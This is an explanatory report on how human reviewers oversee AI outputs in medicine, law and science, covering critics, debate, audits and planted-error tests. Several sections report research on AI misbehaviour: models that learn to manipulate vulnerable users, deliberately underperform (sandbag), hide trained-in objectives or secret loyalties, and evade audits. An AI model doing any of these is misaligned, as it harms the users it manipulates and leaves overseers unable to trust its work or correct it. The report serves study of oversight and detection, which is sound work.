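If training cuts the plain errors from 140 to 28 and hidden errors rise from 60 to 75, total errors fall by almost half, from 200 to 103. But the number that escape review rises slightly, from 71 to about 74, because doctors still miss 95% of the hidden errors. The share of errors they catch drops from 64.5% to 28%. The hospital would see the doctors' corrections fall from 129 to 29 and probably conclude that the scribe had become much safer.

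Errors can also be concentrated among particular users. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A random sample of 50 users from that population would have a 36% chance of including no vulnerable ones. Similarly, a hospital that tests a tool only with its most careful doctors might never see how the tool behaves with hurried or inexperienced ones.

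None of this requires the model to intend anything, unlike deliberate underperformance. A selection process that keeps whatever reviewers accept is enough.

Experts have an advantage if they know things the raters didn't. A cardiologist may easily spot a mistake that would convince most people who compare chatbots online. The advantage shrinks if the tool is trained on cardiologists' approval, or if catching the error requires time or access to a source that neither experts nor raters have.

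Developers can reduce the problem by giving raters the full record and enough time to use it, or by rewarding results that software can verify. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. They prove that their penalty is the smallest change that stops training from increasing sycophancy. However, it requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and they have not tested it in practice.

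Reviewers who buy a finished tool can't change its training, but they can use checks that the tool wasn't trained to pass. In the programming task, the full set of tests caught faulty programs that had passed every test the raters wrote. A hospital could similarly compare a random sample of signed notes with the recordings and keep the results out of the data it sends to the vendor. AI critics, which search an answer for errors, may also help, as long as they weren't trained to win the same raters' approval.

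## Deliberate underperformance and hidden objectives

Training on human approval can make a model's errors more persuasive even if nothing in the model aims at that. In sandbagging, by contrast, a model deliberately performs below its ability. If an AI medication checker could recognise a dangerous drug interaction but reports none, the doctor sees the same clean result that a weaker tool would give.

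Most missed drug interactions will have a more ordinary cause than sandbagging. The model may never have learned about the interaction, in which case no rewording of the request will bring it out. Or it may have learned about the interaction but received a vague request, such as "summarise this medication list", and would have named the interaction if the doctor had asked whether any two of the drugs are dangerous together. A model may also decline to give medical advice, but the doctor can see the refusal. A sandbagging model could give a better answer to the request it received, but presents a worse one as its best.

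An expert who rewords a question and gets a better answer learns that the model had the ability, but not why it did not use it the first time.

Researchers mostly study sandbagging in models they have built or instructed to underperform. Their experiments are evidence about how hard sandbagging would be to notice, but not about how often it happens in clinics, law firms or hiring.

### Why reading the answer cannot settle it

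How far an answer should change a reviewer's mind depends on the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(this answer, if the model is holding back) / P(this answer, if the model is unable)

To get the odds of sandbagging after reading an answer, the reviewer multiplies the earlier odds by this ratio. Suppose one medication checker in 100 holds back, so the odds start at 1 to 99. If a weak checker and a capable one holding back would both miss the interaction, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 99, even after the reviewer reads 500 more answers of this kind.

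Expertise doesn't help a reviewer tell deliberate underperformance from a lack of ability. A pharmacologist may be certain that an answer is wrong where a junior doctor has doubts, but the answer is equally wrong in both cases.

The argument depends on the two models giving the same answers, and a model that held back clumsily might give different ones. It might name an obscure interaction but miss one that every medical student knows. The ratio would then be above 1, and an expert would be well placed to notice. But models that aren't holding back also have uneven abilities, so this pattern would probably be weak evidence of deliberate underperformance.

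### Scoring worse than chance

One test for deliberate underperformance uses only outputs and has a clear logic. Forensic neuropsychologists, who examine people for legal cases, can use multiple-choice questions to test whether someone who reports memory loss is faking it. A person who doesn't know the answers will guess, and will be right about as often as chance predicts. To do much worse than that, the person has to recognise the right answers and avoid them.

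On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives 25 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 4.3

A score of 12 is three standard deviations below the average for guessing. Someone who was guessing would score 12 or less only about one time in a thousand, so the score is good evidence that the person knew many of the answers. A score of 25 is not evidence either way, because someone who knows none of the answers and someone who deliberately gets 75 wrong can both get it.

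The test therefore catches only people who fake so heavily that they score below chance. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) points out that such scores are rare even among people who are faking, and that clinicians get most of their detection power from combining several tests.

Cacioli applied the same logic to three small language models. Each answered 500 questions in each of four subjects, first normally and then with an instruction to underperform deliberately. The questions had ten options, so chance was 10%. No model scored below chance in any subject when told to underperform, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

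Two of the models, Qwen and Phi, largely did not follow the instruction and gave the same answer as before to between 61% and 89% of the questions. Only Llama clearly complied, by favouring certain positions in the list of options. It chose the fifth or sixth option 58% of the time, regardless of where the right answer was. Always choosing the same position gets about a tenth of ten-option questions right, so this kind of underperformance pulls the score towards chance but not below it.

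The models didn't score below chance when told to underperform. But when Cacioli told them to pick the least likely answer, Qwen and Phi fell well below chance, to as little as 2.4%. These two could apparently find the right answer and avoid it. Larger models may interpret the instruction to underperform differently.

Cacioli (2026) rotated the answer options in a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, to check whether Llama was following the positions or something in the wording. Llama chose the fifth option about half the time both before and after the rotation. It scored 72.1% when the right answer was fifth and 4.3% when it was first, compared with 38% overall when answering normally. The main test planned in advance was less clear, because Llama kept the same letter on only 37.3% of questions and the plan had required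 more than half.

A lopsided spread of answers might therefore be a warning sign where the below-chance test fails. The evidence so far comes from one small model given one very explicit instruction, and the false-alarm rate of this sign is unknown.

Neither method suits most professional work. A clinical note or a legal brief has no fixed set of options, so there is no chance-level score to fall below. A hospital could run the below-chance test on a tool that labels X-rays as showing a fracture or not, if it had archived images with known answers. Even then, a score far below 50% might only mean that the tool had swapped the two labels.

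### Finding a hidden objective

A model could also have a hidden objective, a goal it acquired in training that its users don't know about. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) built a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it.

"Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" tested whether four teams could find an objective that researchers had trained into a model. The researchers first trained the model on documents describing systematic errors in the reward models used for RLHF, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The resulting model tended to do whatever it had learned that reward models score highly, including things the researchers had never rewarded. The teams knew nothing about the objective or the training beforehand. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three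 found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model requests and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

The difference could partly reflect the people involved, since the restricted group had only one team. Teams that could search the training data had a fairly direct route to the answer, because it contained the documents about reward models. The result is better evidence for the value of seeing the training data than for that of reading a model's internal activity.

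### Audits that compare levels of access

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison on many more models by having an AI agent do the auditing. The researchers trained 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 unwanted behaviours, such as inventing citations or being secretly loyal to a country. Further training made the models less likely to admit to the behaviour when asked. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each audit with ten guesses about the behaviour. The researchers counted an audit as successful if any guess was right.

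| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Records of a standard set of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| A tool that has the model continue many varied texts | 58.0% |
| A tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tool had a second AI write varied opening texts, let the model continue each one, and returned the results to the agent. It didn't use the model's internals. Much of its advantage came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and the gains were modest on models that had learned from example conversations.

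Tools that used the model's internal activity helped in some cases. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that were trained on documents and then given the weaker of two kinds of training against admitting the behaviour. For the corresponding models trained on conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%.

Extra access can lower the success rate, as the honesty tool did. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes barely used a tool, couldn't separate useful results from noise, or saw relevant evidence but didn't form a hypothesis from it. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable auditor might well get more out of the same tools.

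These results don't show that reviewing outputs is enough. Even the agent that could only chat with the model could choose its questions and ask as many as its budget allowed, whereas a lawyer reading a draft sees one answer to one request. A behaviour that appears only in certain circumstances may never come up in that lawyer's cases.

#### Planted biases in medical models

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, ran comparable audits on medical models. They trained each version of a small open model to have one of three biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor received ten answers in which a model had shown its bias and could then question the model. In some audits it could also use one of three tools that read or altered the model's internal activity.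 A second AI scored the auditor's conclusion from 1 to 5.

Across 163 models, the auditor identified the race bias most easily and the age bias least easily. All three internal tools helped the auditor identify the race bias, but steering the model towards honesty made the auditor's conclusions about the age bias 0.21 points worse.

In the race audits, when one model chose the biased answer to a medical question, a tool that translates internal activity into words produced "minimal" and "minimizing" alongside the patient's ethnicity. A doctor who could read only the answer would have seen a cautious dose, which is often reasonable.

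Internal tools mattered less when a model's written reasoning openly used the patient's race, gender or age. The auditor without those tools did best on these models. A clinician who reads the reasoning could also notice the use of these traits, if the product displays it.

Someone who already suspected a racial bias could also find it by running a paired test on the model's outputs. Wang and colleagues used much the same method to check that their training had worked. Internal tools are most useful for a bias that nobody has thought to test for.

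Wang and colleagues worry most that the models in such experiments may be unrealistic. Training a model to have one bad habit can damage its other abilities, and the damage seems to affect what an audit finds. The tool that produces words uncovered more about the bias in race-biased models that had kept more of their medical accuracy, but less in gender-biased models that had kept more of their general chat quality. It is therefore hard to say how well any of these tools would work on a commercial medical model.

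#### Access and sandbagging

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had one team build models that underperformed and another try to identify them. AISI's paper *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* reports very little success with methods that relied on outputs alone. Methods that examined the models' internal activity were more promising but error-prone.

Retraining was the most effective remedy. The second team trained the models on correct solutions to the tasks they seemed bad at, and a single example from the same test restored full performance in every case. But honest models improved too, so improvement didn't reliably show that a model had been underperforming on purpose.

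A large improvement after retraining can be weak evidence that a model was sandbagging. Suppose, hypothetically, that retraining produces such an improvement in 80% of sandbagging models and 20% of honest ones, a likelihood ratio of 4. If one model in 100 is sandbagging, seeing the improvement raises the probability of sandbagging only from 1% to about 4%.

Retraining improves the model whichever explanation is right, so a hospital that only wants a better tool might not care which one it is. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to trust the model with other work, because a model that underperforms deliberately may deceive in other ways too. Retraining requires access that AISI says outside testers often lack. It also requires examples of correct work, which are hard to produce for open-ended tasks.

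### How confident outside evaluators are

Hospitals and law firms can't run most of these checks, so they depend on developers and the few outsiders to whom developers give access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that catastrophic harm from one form of sandbagging is likely to be mitigated. The limitations it lists include the possibilities that covert capabilities are stronger, and that models recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

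METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's Risk Report on misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. But they call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

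The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged the company's account of its models without examining the models. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions. METR expects different terms for future reviews.

Their agreement also concerns only catastrophes, and a hospital or law firm would want to know about smaller failures too. A medication checker that quietly missed some drug interactions could harm many patients and still fall far short of a catastrophe. Jurkovic and colleagues based their agreement mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, so it offers less reassurance about more capable models.

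## AI critics and debate as help for the reviewer

A hospital that can't examine a commercial model can still give its doctors a second AI that looks for faults in the model's output. This is one method of scalable oversight, which aims to help people supervise AI on tasks they can't fully judge on their own.

Most of these methods assume that people can check an objection more easily than they can find it. A lawyer may not notice that a brief relies on an overruled case, but can confirm the error in minutes once someone names the decision that overruled it. The assumption is less reliable in medicine, where an objection such as "the fatigue points to a different disease" may be as hard to judge as the original diagnosis.

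To test a method, researchers need a person who can't judge the task alone, an AI helper and a known right answer. They compare how often the person is right with and without the helper. Hard questions with known answers are scarce, so researchers usually create the difficulty themselves. They may hide the text that the answer depends on, ask lay people about a specialised subject, or plant a flaw and record where it is.

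### Critique

The simplest kind of help is a list of possible flaws.

1. An AI model, the critic, receives the original request, the answer and any source document.
2. It lists possible flaws, often quoting the passage that contains each one.
3. The person accepts or rejects each criticism, adds any others, and decides whether the answer can stand.

A wrong answer gets through review if the critic leaves out the flaw or the reviewer rejects a sound criticism. The reviewer may also believe an invented criticism and spoil a correct answer.

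Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested whether a model's criticisms help people find flaws in summaries of stories and articles. Paid workers wrote some summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Other workers looked for flaws, alone or with a list of eight criticisms from a model. They found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the list. The list made little difference to how long they took or to the share of their own criticisms that were valid (73% without it, 71% with it).

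Even with help, the workers missed more than half of the planted flaws. The model may also have detected flaws it didn't list. Saunders and colleagues found that it was better at identifying flawed answers than at naming their flaws, and they saw no clear sign that larger models closed this gap. An empty list of criticisms is therefore weak evidence that an answer is sound.

#### Critics for code

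In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI studied code that ChatGPT had written for real requests. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and describe each one, then trained a critic called CriticGPT on contractors' ratings of its criticisms. Training on ratings can teach a model to sound convincing, but these raters had a description of the bug, so they could more easily tell whether a criticism had found it.

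CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. When the code contained ChatGPT's own errors instead of inserted bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's criticisms to the human ones in 63% of cases.

The critic also reported bugs that did not exist, more often than people did. When set to list more problems, it caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones. People who started from the critic's list and deleted the problems they didn't believe were real caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, with fewer false reports.

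McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had already rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with the criticism in view, and they lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. In a separate check without criticisms, second contractors rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. This comparison overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had picked out. But it shows that a critic can find errors in answers a paid reviewer has approved.

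#### The cost of false alarms

An AI critic can catch every unsafe answer if it also flags many acceptable ones. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) describes an AI judge that screened 120 AI answers to clinical questions. A majority of the physicians in the study considered eight of the answers (6.7%) unsafe. The judge caught all eight, but it flagged about 53 answers (44%) in total, so a doctor reviewing its flags would have had to dismiss about 45 of them.

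Most of these flags seem to have been mistaken. In a separate set, two clinicians reviewed 46 answers that this judge had rated unsafe and a second AI judge had rated safe, and they found all 46 safe.

### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI models receive the same question and argue for opposite answers over several rounds, each responding to the other. A person reads the exchange and chooses an answer.

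For the man with chest discomfort after meals, one model would argue for acid reflux and the other for angina. The second would probably point out that nobody had asked whether the discomfort also comes on when he climbs stairs. The doctor could then ask him, which is more useful than deciding which model argued better.

Debate depends on lies being harder to tell convincingly than to refute. A wrong answer can still win if the model defending the right one misses the decisive argument, or if the refutation is so long that the judge loses patience. The experiments described here always gave the judge one right answer and one wrong one. In practice, both may be wrong, as when a doctor is choosing between reflux and angina and the patient has neither.

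#### Debates about stories the judge hadn't read

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used people as debaters, mostly from New York University's debate team, to stand in for future AI. The debaters had read a science-fiction story and could show the judge short quotations from it. The judge hadn't read the story, and tried to answer a difficult question about it. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. The judge's score was

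log₂(*p*) − 0.05 × *t*

where *p* is the final probability given to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stopped at once with 90% on the right answer scored about −0.15, while one with 90% on the wrong answer scored about −3.3. The formula therefore rewarded honest probabilities and charged a little for each extra round.

For comparison, judges in other sessions had a single adviser, whom the researchers assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with the single adviser.

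When judges of a debate got the answer wrong, the debater defending the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence in 46% of cases, and the judge had stopped too early in 33%. With a single adviser instead of a debate, 52% of judges' errors happened because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage over a single adviser.

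A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did find an advantage with AI debaters. They used similar questions and had software mark which quotations were genuine.

| Experiment | Judges | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | People | – | 74% | 84% |
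| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a second model rated most convincing. AI judges then became more accurate with debate but less accurate with a single adviser. An ordinary chatbot is a single adviser, so this result is a reason to worry about products that become more persuasive. However, the experiment's adviser was designed to be wrong half the time, and a good medical or legal tool is wrong much less often.

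Much of the benefit probably came from hiding the story from the judge, because each genuine quotation then supplied a piece of the missing source. In a 2026 review of earlier work, Carro and colleagues, whose own experiment appears below, note that debate does not consistently beat answering directly when the judge has the same information as the debaters. A lawyer who hasn't read a cited case is in much the same position as the judges who couldn't see the story, but the results may not carry over to a radiologist looking at the same scan as the AI.

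### Judges who already have an opinion

Reviewers usually know what the AI answered before they start checking. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recreated this situation in *Confirmation bias* with 192 people recruited online. The questions were hard, and GPT-4 answered 75% of them correctly. Participants knew it was usually but not always right. Half of them read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall.

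A small example shows how both can be true. On 100 such questions, a person who always agrees with the model gets 75 right. If the arguments lead that person to reject 10 of the model's 25 wrong answers and 10 of its 75 right ones, the score is still 75. To raise the score, a method has to help people tell right answers from wrong ones, not just make them more sceptical of every answer.

In a second study, participants checked GPT-4's answers by searching online. They became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

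Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a chatbot outperformed both people alone and the chatbot alone. They concluded that participants' own knowledge probably contributed, since people can answer the questions they know and defer to the model on the rest. Experts can do this well in their own field, but the benefit shrinks as models learn more of what experts know.

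In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on 507 people. Participants chose between two statements on scientific and technical subjects that few lay people know well, before and after reading the arguments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of the debate. Debate raised accuracy significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

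The debate group started about 10 points lower, so some of its gain may be due to chance. The final scores differ by 9 points, which is too little to be reliable with groups of about 90 and 80 people. After debate, participants still chose the wrong statement more than 40% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Combining several people's answers helped more: group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when the researchers pooled judges' choices after the debate and gave confident judges more weight. Letting people discuss the debate added nothing. For a clinic, this would favour asking two or three doctors to record separate verdicts before they talk.

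An organisation might prefer to have an AI judge the debate because it would be much cheaper, but the results are mixed. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate significantly improved GPT-5.2's accuracy, from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which was not a significant change, and none of the three small open models improved significantly. By contrast, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that AI judges given human profiles reached 78.5% accuracy on claims about COVID-19, compared with 70.1% for people.

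These methods may also work less well as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a comparison of four oversight games. Debate succeeded most often, but all four succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

### Experts as judges

Students, paid annotators and people recruited online did most of the judging in these experiments. It is hard to find debate experiments in which doctors, lawyers or recruiters judged cases from their own work.

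#### Scientists judging criticisms

The best evidence on professionals comes from a study of critique. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists judge 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI models. The scientists assessed papers in their own subfields, judging whether each criticism was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence.

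GPT-5.2 met all three standards in 60.0% of its criticisms, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human reviewer, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported. About 26% of the issues they raised did not appear in any human review.

Two AI reviewers raised the same point 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers, so adding a second AI probably broadens a review less than adding a second person. Common weaknesses of the AI reviewers included poor knowledge of a subfield's methods, losing track of long files and exaggerating minor issues.

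The scientists spent 469 hours on this, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism. Checking an objection may be easier than finding it, but in specialised work it still takes time.

In a larger trial, the AI conference AAAI-26 gave every main-track submission an AI review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and organisers, who preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. Preference is an uncertain guide to accuracy, since approval rose in the disputed RLHF experiment but accuracy did not. The AI reviews were also longer than readers wanted, contained some misreadings of equations and tables, and did not reliably separate important problems from small ones.

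#### Doctors editing a model's answers

In HealthBench (2025), OpenAI tested whether physicians could improve on a model's work. Physicians answered the benchmark's requests either alone or by editing answers from OpenAI's models. According to *Medmarks* (2026), HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations, with 48,562 scoring criteria written by 262 physicians.

Physicians' edits improved answers from September 2024 models, and physicians working alone scored lowest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. With April 2025 models, the benefit of physician involvement largely disappeared. DHInsights reports that the human responses were no longer significantly better than the AI's.

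The newer answers may have contained few errors that a physician could fix, or the physicians may have overlooked the errors that remained. Their edits may also have improved the answers in ways the criteria didn't reward. An average score can't distinguish between these explanations, and it could hide a few edits that removed something dangerous, so it doesn't show that doctors no longer need to review AI answers. OpenAI also notes that doctors don't usually write chat-style answers to medical questions.

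Its successor, *HealthBench Professional*, is closer to a clinician's own work. It uses requests that clinicians bring to ChatGPT, such as help with a consultation, a document or medical research.

### Planted errors in scientific papers

The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study had no answer key, but planting errors in papers provides one. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, then ran the papers through general AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 errors, and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

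The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that statement, a careful reviewer would ask whether the authors had tried several analyses and reported only the ones that worked. AI judges of clinical notes also missed omissions, and fact-by-fact questions helped them. A checklist of required disclosures might similarly help systems that review papers.

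Combining different models helped much more than rerunning one model, which found nothing new. But someone has to read the comments. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper, and Litvak did not measure how many were false alarms. At the pace of the scientists in Kim and colleagues' study, judging 51 comments would take about eight hours. All the systems together made 3,641 comments, or 364 per paper, including duplicates.

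#### What tools add

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Most systems had a false-alarm rate below 10% on unaltered copies of the papers.

The table shows the share of astrophysics errors that each system caught. All three systems had the same detailed instructions. Claude Code uses the model in the first column but can also run programs and fetch papers. Skepthical, which the researchers built, combines models from several companies and always retrieves the cited papers.

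| Type of error | Claude Opus 4.7 alone | Claude Code | Skepthical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 79% | 91% | 80% |
| Mathematics | 55% | 71% | 74% |
| Misdescribed citations | 21% | 27% | 47% |
| General issues | 58% | 56% | 82% |
| All | 53% | 61% | 71% |

Tools helped most when they supplied information the model lacked. Models found wrong numbers by running code and misdescribed citations by reading the cited papers. Retrieval gave no such advantage in machine learning, probably because the models had already learned that literature well. Even the best system missed more than half of the misdescribed citations in astrophysics.

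### A better display with little gain in accuracy

A critic's findings also have to reach the reviewer in a usable form. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking an AI agent that searches the web. In one task, the agent calculated how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find one, and only three of the people involved noticed.

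The researchers then compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so the comparison is only suggestive, but people who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

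For the final experiment, the team built an interface that showed the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Twelve employees of a large technology company each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the original display for four and the new interface for the other four.

| | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
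| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy is two more correct judgements out of 48, which could easily be chance. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because a reviewer who feels sure of a wrong answer is less likely to ask a colleague or run another test.

The interface's green ticks may have contributed. The researchers prepared them from the agent's own account of its work. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a tick.

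### Why mathematics is easier to check

Mathematicians can avoid much of this problem with a proof checker such as Lean. A person or an AI writes the proof in a formal language, where each step must follow by fixed rules from definitions, axioms or earlier steps. A small program checks every step and rejects the proof if any step fails. AI systems proved famous open problems in 2026, and Lean verified many of the proofs. Nobody had to follow a long argument to know it was valid, and persuasive writing could not get a wrong proof accepted.

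People still have to judge whether the AI proved the right statement. A perfect number equals the sum of its divisors other than itself, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Suppose someone wants a proof that no odd number above 1 is perfect, but the formal definition mistakenly counts each number among its own divisors. The divisors of any number above 1 then add up to more than the number, so none is perfect and the proof is trivial. Lean would accept the proof, although it has no bearing on the real question. To find the mistake, a reviewer has to read the definition, which is usually far less work than checking the proof of a hard theorem.

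A diagnosis has no such checker, because it doesn't follow from the patient's findings by fixed rules. The history may be incomplete, and the same symptoms fit several diseases. If four in five patients with certain findings have reflux, a doctor who diagnoses reflux in all of them will be wrong about one in five, even with faultless reasoning. Later outcomes can expose the mistake, but only after the doctor has acted.

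Experts can't fully replace the checker either, since they may disagree about the same case. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), a study of clinical AI oversight, had ten annotators rate the same 50 errors in a pilot to measure how much clinicians agree on individual decisions.

Hiring is harder still, because no one sees how rejected applicants would have performed, and two managers may want different things from the same job. An employer could use a formal rule to check that a candidate has the required licence or five years' experience, but could not use one to establish that the candidate is the best choice without first defining "best" completely, and people could reasonably dispute that definition.

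Software can check parts of professional work, such as whether a cited case exists or a dose is within the safe range. A doctor who has software to check the dose can spend more of the review on whether the patient needs the drug.

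## Measuring how many errors reviewers miss

To find out whether an AI critic or a checklist helps its doctors, a hospital has to compare how many errors they miss with and without it. Review records alone can't provide these counts, because doctors don't record the errors they miss.

Complaints and incident reports later reveal some errors that reviewers missed, but only those that someone notices and reports. Charlotin's database of court decisions has the same limitation. *Large-scale observational study of AI-based patient and surgical material verification system* suggests how many errors go unreported. Staff at an eye hospital reported near misses, such as preparing the wrong artificial lens, in 0.048% of operations. After the hospital introduced an automated check, it found near misses in 0.16%, more than three times the reported rate. The two figures come from different periods, so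 part of the difference could be a real change in how often near misses occurred.

### Confidence among people who missed the error

Reviewers' confidence is also unreliable. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills each complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a silent defect that passed the automatic checks participants had to run. In the remaining two, the defect was visible because the checks failed and a comment explained why. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

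In one task, the code had to total a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this error. A test with a charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the correct balance is zero.

Participants failed to fix the silent defect in 43 of the 71 tasks with usable results (61%). In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they fixed the defect and 4.12 when they didn't. A manager who rechecked only the work rated below 4 would have found at most nine of the 43 failures.

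Activity was also a weak sign of effective review, because many people checked the wrong thing.

| How far participants got with a silent defect | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. The largest loss came between the first two rows, where people reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" its own code. Time was a better sign. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of the extra time was probably spent repairing defects after finding them.

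### Planting known errors

Dissanayake and colleagues could count the misses because they had planted the defects, as the researchers did in the experiment with drafted replies to patients. An organisation can do the same in its ordinary work.

1. Choose the kinds of error to test, such as a wrong dose, an invented examination and a missing allergy.
2. Take outputs that someone has checked against the source. Put one error in some of them, record it, and leave the rest unaltered.
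3. Have a second expert confirm that each change really is an error.
4. Mix both sorts into the reviewers' normal work without saying which outputs are tests.
5. Intercept each test output before it takes effect.
6. For each kind of error, divide the number caught by the number planted. Count the false alarms on the unaltered outputs.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms under invented names into a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. Fifty of them showed cancer. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, and none reported recognising a test case. If a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report on a test case, the system revealed that it was a test.

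A hospital can't get catch rates from its own records, but it can measure them by planting errors. In the earlier example, doctors corrected 126 plain errors and 3 hidden ones. If they catch 90% of planted plain errors and 5% of planted hidden ones, the notes contained about 126 / 0.9 = 140 plain errors and 3 / 0.05 = 60 hidden ones. The doctors therefore missed about 71 errors. If the hospital had planted only plain errors, it would have applied the 90% rate to all 129 corrections and estimated about 14 missed errors.

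A small test leaves a lot of room for error. If reviewers miss a share *m* of errors, they catch all 20 planted errors with probability (1 − *m*)²⁰. That probability falls to 5% when

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

so a perfect score on 20 errors still allows a true miss rate of up to about 14% at 95% confidence. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses the same formula for AI drafts that pass an audit. Showing that reviewers miss less than 1% would take about 300 planted errors, all caught, and that is for one kind of error. If reviewers catch 16 of 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%.

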